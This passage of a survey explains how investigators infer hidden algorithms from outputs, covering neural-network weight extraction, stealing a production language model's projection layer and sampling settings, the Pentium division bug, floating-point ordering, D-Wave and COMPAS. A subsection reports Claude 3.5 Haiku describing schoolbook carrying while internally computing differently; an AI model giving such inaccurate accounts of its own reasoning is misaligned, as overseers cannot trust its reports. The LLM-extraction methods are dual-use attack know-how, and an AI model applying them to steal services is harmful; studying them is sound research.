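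They needed under an hour and about 3 million queries to recover a network with about 100,000 weights and constants and one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) of 128 units. The copy's output was never off by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Recovering a network with three layers of weights, about 4,000 in total, took about 370,000 queries, and the maximum error was below 10⁻¹².

These results assume that the investigator knows the number of layers and units, can submit any input, and receives the raw output at 64-bit precision. Precision matters because errors grow from layer to layer. Without corrections, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second and could prevent recovery of the third.

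The method for finding signs also took time that grew exponentially with the number of units. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a much faster one and demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. Their experiments started from the correct sizes of the weights and recovered only the signs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*. When Foerster and colleagues ran the steps for recovering sizes and signs together, they couldn't get past the third layer.

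Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to recovering the sizes of the weights. In deep networks, a single change of slope may not provide enough independent equations, and results from units in later layers can look as if they belong to the current layer. After correcting for both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using only queries and answers. Those networks had only eight units per layer, and the copies were accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of the input space. Researchers can now recover almost all of a deep, narrow network or recover a wide layer precisely, but nobody has yet done both from start to finish on a network of the size companies use.

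### Neural networks that return only labels

If an image classifier returns only "dog" or "car", the investigator can't measure slopes, but can find inputs where the label changes and follow the boundary between the two labels. The boundary is flat where no unit switches and bends where it meets a unit's switching point, so the investigator can use these bends in place of changes in slope.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to recover networks in this way, but its search for signs was too slow to handle more than four hidden units. Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported recovering 935,370 weights and constants from a classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers. It estimated that the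 earlier method would have needed on the order of 2²⁵⁶ steps for the same network.

Like L*, the method relies on choosing the queries. Carlini and colleagues contrast it with a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest for an investigator who has only a fixed record of inputs and outputs. Even deciding whether a three-unit network could have produced such a record is NP-complete.

Researchers still dispute how far the label-only method extends. It can't recover a unit that has no effect on the shape of the boundary, although its authors expect such units to be rare in normally trained networks. Liu and colleagues argue that the fourth hidden layer of the large example was a special case, because it was much narrower than the layer before it and so avoided the usual difficulties with depth. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up the slowest step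 by several orders of magnitude, and extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network.

### Architecture and training choices

Nearly all of this work assumes the network's architecture is known, but an outsider usually doesn't know it. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption for networks of the type described above. They guess the number of units in a layer, starting from one, and run part of the weight recovery for each guess. If the guess is too high, the weights calculated for the next layer end in one zero for each unit that doesn't exist. For example, a guess of 23 for a layer with 20 units gives exactly three zeros.

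They recovered the correct architecture of every network they tested. The largest network they report in detail classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The faster of their two methods copied it in 44 minutes using about 8 million queries, with a maximum error of around 10⁻⁸. For some of the other networks, they supplied the correct signs to one of the methods, so not every result is a complete recovery.

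For simpler models, an investigator can try several forms and keep whichever one predicts the answers to new queries. Tramèr and colleagues did this for details that Amazon and BigML hadn't documented. Two versions of logistic regression for more than two labels calculate probabilities differently, and the researchers could tell from the probabilities returned that Amazon used one version and BigML the other. They could not have told from the labels alone, because both versions choose a label in the same way.

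Training choices, such as the procedure that adjusted the weights, leave weaker traces. To detect them, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, built a large collection of digit classifiers with known settings and recorded their answers to a common set of queries. They then trained a second model to predict the settings from the answers. Its predictions are statistical, and it can choose only among settings that occurred in the collection.

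### Production language models

Commercial language models are far larger than any network in the extraction experiments above, but outsiders have recovered one part of them. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, called the embedding projection layer, to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The length of the list is the model's hidden dimension.

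The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the internal list has numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. With two internal numbers and three tokens, the third score would be a fixed combination of the first two (unless one of those two were a multiple of the other). An investigator who collects enough lists of scores can find the hidden dimension by counting the independent directions in which they vary.

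Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used ordinary customer access to recover the whole projection layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found that the models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole projection layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

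They recovered the layer only up to symmetries, meaning that different tables would work equally well if the earlier layers changed to match. The method doesn't recover those earlier layers, which do most of the calculation, so the results aren't enough to run a copy of the model. Extraction of the inner layers is at an early stage. For example, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studies a kind of block that many language models contain, but in isolation from the rest of a network.

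The procedure that picks each token is easier to infer. Many services remove the unlikely tokens, then choose at random among the rest in proportion to the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number k of the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold p.

An investigator can tell top-k sampling from nucleus sampling by sending each of several prompts many times. If the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 after one prompt, top-k sampling with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 both leave the first two, so the outputs look the same. If the probabilities after another prompt are 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, top-k sampling still leaves two tokens but nucleus sampling leaves four. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation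 System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) presents methods for identifying the sampling procedure from generated text and applies them to several open models and to ChatGPT.

If the original probabilities are available, division gives the settings. In the first prompt, removing the last two tokens raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.625, so the service kept 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 of the total probability. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) uses comparisons like this in stages. It checks first for temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even, then for nucleus sampling, and finally for top-k sampling applied before nucleus sampling. These comparisons don't reveal which language model produced the probabilities, which a later section covers.

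### Programs

A program can contain loops and conditions in any combination, so the investigator has no fixed list of numbers to find. Program synthesis searches for a program that fits a set of known inputs and outputs.

*IReEn* (2020) applies this to black boxes in repeated rounds. The investigator sends random inputs to the system and records the outputs. A neural network trained to write programs then proposes several candidates, and each is scored by how many of the recorded examples it reproduces. If the best candidate reproduces only two out of four, the next round gives the network examples that this candidate got wrong. The rounds continue until a candidate reproduces every example or the investigator gives up.

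Many candidate programs can match every answer collected so far. Suppose a system returns 3 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 9 for the list 9, 4. "Return the first number" and "return the largest number" both fit, and the list 4, 9 would separate them. An investigator who sends random inputs might take a while to find one that separates the remaining candidates, especially if they differ only under a rare condition. It is usually better to compare the candidates and query an input on which they disagree.

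Language models can also write candidate programs and choose queries. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng et al., 2025) tested whether they could work out the rules of simple, controlled black boxes. The models did poorly when they only received observations they hadn't chosen. Choosing their own queries helped, but they still fell short of Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability for each candidate rule and updates them all after every answer.

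The data from a model's chosen queries helped that model more than it helped other models. This suggests that the models were often checking their own guesses instead of looking for inputs that would help any model tell the candidates apart. The study appeared in May 2025, and newer models may well do better. Bayesian inference also has the advantage of starting with a suitable set of candidate rules, which an investigator of a real system would first have to come up with.

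### Exact recovery and close imitation

Solving for a formula's weights or a tree's splits can recover the system's whole function, apart from rounding and changes that don't affect the output, whereas a copy trained on the system's answers usually behaves like the system.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov give a definition that covers both. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for an input drawn at random from the set. For a system that returns labels, setting ε to zero makes 1 − δ the minimum agreement rate. Setting δ to zero requires the outputs to differ by at most ε on essentially every input, and the maximum errors reported above are of this stricter kind. The researchers could calculate them because they had the original weights to compare with the recovered ones. Someone investigating a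 real service doesn't have the original weights and can only compare the two models' answers to more queries.

The tree experiments also show how much an agreement rate depends on the inputs. One copy of a spam-detection tree agreed with the original on 100.00% of random inputs but on only 87.20% of real emails, probably because the random inputs missed some of the leaves that real emails reach. Tramèr and colleagues imitated neural networks from labels alone, using an average of 108,200 queries per network. These copies agreed with the originals slightly more often on ordinary test data (99.16%) than on random inputs (98.24%).

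A high agreement rate is also weak evidence about the form of the original. The investigator chooses the form of a trained copy, so a decision tree could closely imitate a neural network that contains no splits like the tree's. Solving for exact weights gives better evidence of form if the investigator keeps some queries back for testing. A logistic formula recovered from three answers might match a fourth by luck, but it would be very unlikely to predict a hundred fresh probabilities to nine decimal places if the lender used something else.

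## Can outputs show which algorithm is at work when several give the same answers?

Mergesort and quicksort return the same result for every list of numbers, so sorted lists alone can't show which one a system runs. To tell functionally equivalent algorithms apart, an investigator has to find a difference in something other than their outputs.

Sometimes a different kind of input is enough to tell the algorithms apart. If a system sorts people by age and two of them are 40, a standard mergesort keeps those two in their original order, while many versions of quicksort may swap them. Other clues may also come from characteristic mistakes, the way the system rounds numbers, scores it returns along with its answers, or slowdowns on certain inputs.

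### Wrong answers from the Pentium

In 1994, an engineer worked out how Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers, mostly from a short list of divisions that it got wrong. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, had noticed that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. Andreas Kaiser then ran about 25 billion random reciprocals on a Pentium and posted the 23 failures he found to an internet newsgroup.

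Tim Coe, a chip designer who had worked on similar hardware, wrote Kaiser's 23 failing numbers in binary and found that 21 of them fell just short of three times a power of two (*Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, 1995). Doubling a number doesn't change whether it fails, so we can compare the shortfalls by scaling them to the same power of two. Three of Kaiser's numbers show the pattern.

| Failing number | Written as | Shortfall, scaled to 3 × 2³⁰ |
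|---|---|---|
| 3,221,224,323 | 3 × 2³⁰ − 1,149 | 1,149 |
| 26,388,276,711,601 | 3 × 2⁴³ − 2,355,023 | 287.5 |
| 824,633,702,441 | 3 × 2³⁸ − 18,391 | 71.8 |

Each shortfall is about a quarter of the one above it. Coe reasoned that the shortfall created a pattern in the remainder that triggered the fault, and that a smaller shortfall triggered the same fault at a later step. Decimal long division multiplies the remainder by ten at each step. If a pattern a quarter the size triggers the same fault at a later step, the chip must be multiplying its remainder by four each time. It therefore works in base 4 and produces two binary digits of the answer per step.

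The chip's speed supported this conclusion. Intel's data book gave 39 clock cycles for the longest type of division, which produces roughly 64 binary digits. Producing two digits per cycle would take 32 cycles, plus a few for setup and rounding. A divider that produced one digit per cycle would need at least 64.

Coe filled in other details from his knowledge of chip design. He assumed that the chip used SRT division, in which each base-4 digit of the answer can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large. In a decimal version, the answer to 87 ÷ 3 could start with the digit 3, which is too large, followed by −1, giving 30 − 1 = 29.

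The fault also affected only about one in a billion of Kaiser's reciprocals. Coe could explain this only by supposing that the chip stored each remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries not yet added in, as designers often do to save time. The fault would then occur only when both numbers had long runs of 1s in the same places, which requires a very particular series of earlier steps.

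Coe wrote a program with these features, ran failing numbers and their neighbours through it, and looked for conditions that occurred only in the failures. Kaiser had tested only reciprocals, but the program's results suggested that other divisions would fail at an earlier step and so have larger errors. Coe looked for the smallest pair of whole numbers that would fail as early as possible, and found 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. He didn't have a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and tried the division there. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374, an error of about one part in 16,000. The error for Nicely's reciprocal was about four parts in a billion.

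Coe's newsgroup posts (1994) list six more divisions that he expected the chip to get wrong, such as 41.999999 ÷ 35.9999999, and it got all six wrong. He also tried two divisions halfway between the risky cases, and the chip got both right. A fault this specific is unlikely to appear in two independent designs, which is why courts have treated shared errors as evidence of copying.

### What the wrong answers left open

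Intel published its own explanation in Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994), which Coe received on 2 December. The Pentium chose each digit of the answer from a lookup table, using the first few binary digits of the remainder and the divisor. Five entries contained 0 when they should have contained 2. SRT division can recover from a slightly wrong digit, but choosing 0 instead of 2 can leave a remainder almost four times the permitted size, which later digits can't correct.

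Coe had worked out the base, the set of digits and the way the chip stored remainders. He had also found all five groups of divisors at risk, which lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or just below one of these numbers times a power of two. But he had not found the missing table entries. His program chose digits by comparing the remainder with thresholds, and he learned only from Intel that the chip used a table. For divisors just below 3, the program flagged a remainder of 30/8, one step before the fault occurred at the missing entry, 31/8.

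He also couldn't think of a design mistake that would produce these errors, so he had the program subtract the right amounts from the remainder. When he replaced these subtractions with the five wrong entries, the program became simpler. He had already reconstructed every other detail of the design that affected the errors.

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains that for some combinations of remainder and divisor, two different digits are equally correct. Later digits compensate for whichever one the chip chooses, so the final answer is the same. Errors revealed the chip's choices in the five columns of its lookup table that had a wrong entry, but outsiders had no way to determine them in the other columns, which made up most of the table.

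Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the table from its transistors. He reports in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) that 16 entries were missing, not five. The other 11 have no effect on any division, so testing the chip's outputs could not have revealed them.

Shirriff also disputes Intel's account of the cause. Intel blamed a script that left out a few entries when transferring the table to the chip. Shirriff found that the edge of the table closely followed the wrong mathematical boundary, which suggests that someone miscalculated the boundary. He suspects that Intel's "script" was the program that generated the table, in which case Intel's account would be technically true but misleading. The chip's division errors cannot settle the dispute, because they depend on which entries are missing, not on why they are missing.

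The outputs also don't show how Intel made the repair. Shirriff found that Intel had filled every unused entry in that part of the table with 2, rather than just adding the missing entries, as news reports said at the time. Filling them all made the table's circuit about a third smaller. A chip with only the five harmful entries corrected would give the same answer to every division.

### Rounding and the order of addition

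Even when a system has no faults, rounding can make its outputs depend on which algorithm it uses. Computers store most non-whole numbers to limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, give an example in which the order of adding 0.5, 512 and 512.5 in a 16-bit format changes the result. The format can store multiples of 0.5 between 512 and 1,024, but only whole numbers between 1,024 and 2,048. Adding 0.5 and 512 first gives 512.5, and adding the other 512.5 gives 1,025. Adding 512 and 512.5 first gives 1,024.5, which the computer rounds to 1,024. Adding 0.5 to that gives 1,024.5, which it again rounds to 1,024.

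Software libraries and chips rarely document the order in which they add numbers. Trying every order would be impractical, since there are over 14 million billion ways to place the brackets in a sum of 32 numbers, even without rearranging them. Xie and colleagues developed a tool called FPRev that finds the order. It submits a list made up of 1s, a number M and its negative, −M. M is so large that adding any of the 1s to it leaves it unchanged after rounding. The result is therefore the number of 1s that the system adds after M and −M cancel.

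Three such lists of four numbers are enough to tell a system that adds from left to right apart from one that adds the first pair, then the second pair, and then the two totals.

| Numbers submitted | Result, left to right | Result, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M, −M, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M, 1, −M, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, M, −M | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting the result from the length of the list gives the number of inputs that the system has combined by the time M and −M cancel. The basic version of FPRev repeats the test with M and −M in every pair of positions, then reconstructs the order from the smallest groups upwards. This takes 496 tests for 32 numbers, and an improved version usually needs fewer.

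Xie and colleagues found that NumPy, a numerical library, adds 32 numbers by keeping eight running totals. The first total contains the 1st, 9th, 17th and 25th numbers, the second contains the 2nd, 10th, 18th and 26th, and so on. NumPy then combines the eight totals in pairs. NumPy added the numbers in the same order on all the processors they tested, but the order used in other operations, such as matrix multiplication, could vary between processors. A service could therefore follow its declared formula and still differ in the last digit from a reference implementation on another machine. An auditor needs to rule this out before reporting a tiny difference as a departure from the declaration.

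FPRev works only if the system always adds in the same order, whatever the numbers are, and rounds along the way. *CertiSum* (2026) describes exact accumulation, in which the computer keeps enough digits to avoid rounding until the end. Every order then gives the same result, so the outputs can't show which order was used.

### Scores behind the same answer

The probabilities that Amazon and BigML returned showed which version of logistic regression each company used, but the labels could not have shown this. Similarly, two neural networks can give the same answers from different scores, because only the highest score determines the answer.

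In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock). They describe two algorithms that such networks learn, and both start by placing the numbers around a circle.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling this angle also gives 420°.

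Unlike the Clock algorithm's scores, the Pizza algorithm's scores shrink as the two numbers being added get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint gets closer to the centre. If θ is the angle between a possible answer and the correct one, the Clock algorithm gives that answer a score of cos θ. The Pizza algorithm gives it |cos(φ/2)| × cos θ, where φ is the angle between the two numbers. The correct answer has θ = 0, so it scores 1 with the Clock algorithm and |cos(φ/2)| with the Pizza algorithm.

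| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 120° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With a single circle, the Pizza algorithm could not compute 10 + 4, because the midpoint of the two numbers is exactly at the centre. Trained networks use several circles with the numbers in different arrangements, so a pair that is opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. The total scores still vary with the distance between the numbers, but the right answer gets the highest score.

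An investigator who sees only the answers can't tell the two algorithms apart. One who also sees the scores can compare sums that have the same answer but different distances between the numbers. If the scores vary with distance, the network isn't running a pure Clock algorithm, but it isn't necessarily running Pizza either. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learned more complex solutions, and that many ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. Small changes to a network's design could also switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other, so an investigator can't infer the algorithm from the general type of network.

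People can reasonably disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms, as they can about the two versions of Euclid's method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more general method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This method identifies a number by combining partial information about it from several cycles.

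### A language model's account of its own arithmetic

Investigators can ask a language model how it reached an answer, but its explanation is just another output. In 2025, Anthropic reported on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens to get 95.

The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found that one pathway estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. The tracing method captures only part of what happens inside the model, so this account may be incomplete, but it doesn't match the algorithm the model declared.

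The answer 95 is consistent with both methods, and even a wrong answer might not distinguish them. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but so does someone who knows the last digit is 5 and makes a rough estimate that is slightly too low. The researchers could tell the methods apart because they had access to the model's internal activity, which an outside investigator wouldn't have.

### Timing

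Response times can distinguish between algorithms that always give correct answers. A simple version of quicksort always uses the first number in the list to divide the rest. If the list is already in order, every other number goes to the same side, so each round leaves only one fewer number to sort. Sorting 100,000 numbers this way takes about 5 billion comparisons, while mergesort needs at most about 1.7 million, whatever their order. On a shuffled list, the two need broadly similar numbers of comparisons.

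An investigator who doesn't know how fast the operator's computer is can still compare how long it takes to sort a shuffled list and an ordered list of the same length. If the ordered list takes a thousand times longer, the system isn't running mergesort. If both take about the same time, the investigator can rule out this version of quicksort, but not one that chooses its dividing number at random.

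Timing could also help to expose a learned substitute. A typical neural network of fixed size performs the same calculations for every input of a given length, whereas many ordinary algorithms take longer on some inputs than on others. Euclid's method with repeated subtraction took 335 steps for 1,000 and 3 in the earlier example, but it takes only one for 1,000 and 500 if it stops when the two numbers are equal. Constant response times are therefore a reason to doubt that the system is using repeated subtraction. They are only weak evidence for a network, because the operator could be using the faster division method or holding back each answer until a fixed time has passed. Transmission delays can also hide small differences, although repeating each query many times reduces this problem.

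### Was the D-Wave machine a quantum annealer?

The company D-Wave built a machine that it said used quantum annealing, a method that uses quantum effects to find the best solution to a problem. Researchers argued for several years over whether the machine's outputs supported the claim.

The machine works on problems made up of many connected two-way switches. Each connected pair has lower energy either when its switches match or when they differ, and the aim is to find a setting of all the switches with the lowest total energy. If three switches are all connected and each pair has lower energy when its switches differ, at least one pair still has to match. Six of the eight possible settings have just one matching pair, so all six are equally good solutions.

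Quantum annealing starts with the switches in a quantum combination of settings and gradually strengthens the connections between them. Simulated annealing, an ordinary computer algorithm, flips switches at random and gradually becomes less likely to accept changes that raise the energy. Both methods are designed to find the same solutions, so a correct solution doesn't show which one a machine used.

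Boixo and colleagues therefore ran a large set of random problems many times each on the 108-qubit D-Wave One (a qubit is the quantum version of a switch) and recorded how often it found a lowest-energy setting. They then compared these success rates with those of simulated quantum annealing and ordinary simulated annealing. *Quantum Annealing*, a 2014 survey of the field, describes two results that it says people took as proof that the machine was quantum. First, as with simulated quantum annealing, many problems were very easy for the machine and many were very hard, with few in between. Second, the problems that were hard for the machine also tended to be hard for simulated quantum annealing, but the correlation with ordinary simulated annealing was weak.

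*Classical signature of quantum annealing* (2013) objected that a model without quantum effects could produce the same behaviour. Shin, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *How "Quantum" is the D-Wave Machine?*, then tested another classical model on data the other side had released. They treated each qubit as a small magnet free to point in any direction in a plane. An outside magnetic field first held all the magnets sideways, then weakened while the connections between them grew stronger, on the same schedule as in the real machine. The model's success rates correlated with the machine's at least as well as those of simulated quantum annealing did.

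Boixo's comparison gave good evidence against simulated annealing, but it could not distinguish simulated quantum annealing from a classical model it had not included. Simulated quantum annealing also runs efficiently on an ordinary computer, so a close match with it couldn't rule out that an ordinary computer was producing the answers.

*Consistency Tests of Classical and Quantum Models for a Quantum Annealer* (2014) compared three classical models and one quantum model using problems with several equally good solutions. One small problem had 17. The machine and simulated annealing both almost always found one of them, so success rates could not distinguish the two. The researchers instead looked at how often each solution came up. Simulated annealing tends to favour the one solution that is far from the other 16, while quantum theory predicts that a quantum annealer will tend to avoid it.

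In the first version of the paper, which had a different title, the same researchers reported that the machine and the magnet model of Shin and colleagues behaved differently on one set of problems. The model's defenders replied in *Comment on "Distinguishing Classical and Quantum Models for the D-Wave Device"* (2014) that they had never meant it to be an exact description, and that it could reproduce the new results if it also allowed for systematic errors in the machine. Their reply is reasonable, since real machines have such errors, but it weakens the test. The mismatch rules out the original model, and the revised one needs testing on results that its defenders haven't already seen.

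*Reexamining classical and quantum models for the D-Wave One processor* (2014) returned to the random problems and, besides success rates, examined how many lowest-energy settings each problem had and which higher-energy settings the machine produced when it failed. On these measures, neither simulated quantum annealing nor the magnet model fully matched the machine, although the two models closely matched each other. The paper concluded that nobody yet had a complete model of the D-Wave One.

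An observation favours whichever algorithm makes it more probable. If a pattern in the outputs has a 90% chance of appearing under algorithm A and a 1% chance under algorithm B, observing it favours A over B by 90 to 1. If a third algorithm, C, would produce the pattern 95% of the time, the same observation slightly favours C over A. The investigator can still reject B, but has little basis for choosing between A and C.

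Coe's prediction for the Pentium was much harder for a rival explanation to match. A random division had only about a one in 9 billion chance of failing, so any serious alternative would have had to predict failures for the same rare pairs of numbers. Even so, this evidence favoured his model only over designs that would fail on different divisions. It could not show whether the chip used a lookup table or a set of comparisons that chose the same digits, and his model got this wrong.

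## How have investigators reconstructed scoring, pricing and advertising systems?

The researchers who copied Amazon's and BigML's models could send them almost any input. Outsiders can't get a county's risk score for a made-up defendant, or an insurer's quote from a pricing plan that no regulator has approved. They have to use records of real people or the few inputs available to an ordinary customer.

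### Ways of getting data

Simulated accounts give an investigator the most control. For example, the investigator can create two accounts that differ only in stated sex and use them to visit the same websites. But new accounts have no history, so a system may not treat them as it treats long-standing customers. Volunteers' accounts have real histories, though the investigator can't control what is in them.

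| Way of getting data | What the investigator can choose | What the investigator can't choose or may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | the profile and what it does online | the years of history that real customers have |
| Buying the service, as an advertiser does | the advert, the budget and the target audience | other advertisers' bids and each user's history |
| Volunteers' records | the task, the place and the time | the volunteers' past behaviour |
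| Scraping (collecting web pages automatically) | whatever a visitor can enter, such as a postcode | prices or rankings behind a login |
| Regulatory filings | nothing | anything the operator left out of the filing |
| Public-records requests | nothing | inputs that the public body doesn't hold or won't release |

The Tow Center guide points out that even partial access, through records requests, scraping or crowdsourcing, can produce interesting results. In each case, investigators use much the same method. They compare cases that differ in only one respect, infer a rule, and check whether it predicts outputs that were not used to find it. Investigators who can choose the inputs can create matching cases, while those with only records have to find them or adjust for the differences statistically.

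### COMPAS scores in Broward County

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now trading as equivant), is a set of scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in several US states use the scores, and a later section covers *State v. Loomis*, a legal challenge to one such use. The software calculates a raw score from criminal records and questionnaire answers, then converts it into a number from 1 to 10.

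In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica used a public-records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%.

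The reporters then fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict who would get a medium or high score instead of a low one. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and didn't reoffend within two years, the fitted formula gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical black man, it gives 26%. ProPublica based its finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, after adjusting for other factors, on this comparison. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company equivant rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased.

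ProPublica's formula includes whether the person later reoffended, information that did not exist when COMPAS calculated the score. The formula describes which people received higher scores and was not meant to reproduce the calculation.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested how well COMPAS predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to a summary in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. A formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

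This result is very weak evidence about what COMPAS calculates. Two yes-or-no predictors that are each right 65% of the time could agree on every defendant, or on only 30% of them if they never made the same mistake. To find out whether the two-input formula resembles COMPAS, an investigator would have to compare the formula's predictions with COMPAS scores, not with later arrests.

Dressel and Farid had said that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. Its vendor, equivant, disputed this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs. It also suggested that the researchers had developed and tested their short formula on the same data, which can exaggerate accuracy. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the researchers answered that the simple formula matched COMPAS however many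 inputs COMPAS used.

### What the missing answers hide

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula itself. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the raw score as a weighted sum of the defendant's current age, age at first arrest and several subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. The guide lists the items in each subscale but doesn't give the formula for combining them. The researchers added records from the county clerk to ProPublica's data, but could still calculate only some of the items.

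| Subscale | Items the researchers could calculate | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | general |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | violent |
| Work and education | 0 of 12 | both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | general |

For the general score they had 4 of the 26 items, and for the violent score 11 of 26.

Missing items can distort an investigator's estimates of the other items' weights. Suppose a score falls by 0.05 for each year of age and rises by 1 for anyone who has trouble finding work, but the investigator can't see the answers about work. If 80% of 20-year-olds and 20% of 60-year-olds have trouble, the average scores are −0.2 at age 20 and −2.8 at age 60. A regression on age alone would find a fall of 0.065 a year, however large the sample. That is 30% too steep, because the estimate for age includes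 part of the effect of having trouble finding work.

Rudin and colleagues used the lowest scores instead of the averages. In the same example, the lowest score is −1 at age 20 and −3 at age 60, since some people of each age have no trouble finding work. The difference of 2 over 40 years gives the correct 0.05. The method fails if the data contain no such people. If every 20-year-old in the records had trouble finding work, the lowest score at 20 would be 0 and the estimate would be 0.075.

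According to the guide, the two ages are the only inputs that can lower a COMPAS score. So the lowest score at any age should belong to someone whose first arrest was at that age and who has the minimum on every subscale. If the score really depends on age in the way the guide's equation says, those lowest scores should lie on a straight line. In the Broward data they lie on a curve, which the researchers approximated with straight segments. For the violent score they used 92 people and found these slopes:

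| Age | Change in the violent score for each extra year |
|---|---|
| up to about 22 | −0.205 |
| about 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| about 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| over 48 | −0.026 |

This is good evidence against the equation as printed, but it depends on an assumption the researchers could only partly check. They confirmed that, for most ages, the data include someone with no criminal history who was first arrested at that age. They could not confirm that those people also had the minimum scores on the questions about work and drug use.

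The curve could be tested against new records. For the general score, it implies that hardly any 30-year-old in the county should have a raw score below about −1.86. The researchers found a few people clearly below their curves, fewer than ten for each score, and removed them because their recorded ages seemed to be wrong. The ages may well be wrong, but people below the curve are the evidence that would count against it, so their ages need checking against another record.

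The shape of the curve also matters for ProPublica's analysis, which sorted people into three age bands. Under the reconstructed formula, an 18-year-old's violent score starts 0.92 higher than a 24-year-old's, but the regression put both in the "under 25" band. If the black defendants in a band were younger on average than the white ones, the regression's estimate of the effect of race could include a difference that came from age.

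After subtracting the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race as an input. Adding race to a linear model of the general score reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. This evidence is weaker than their evidence about age because neither version of the model predicted the rest of the score well. Most of the rest may depend on questionnaire answers they didn't have.

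They also couldn't explain some individual scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, was in the lowest of the ten groups for violent risk. The formula might give past violence very little weight, or someone might have entered his record wrongly. An outsider with only the score and the court records can't tell which.

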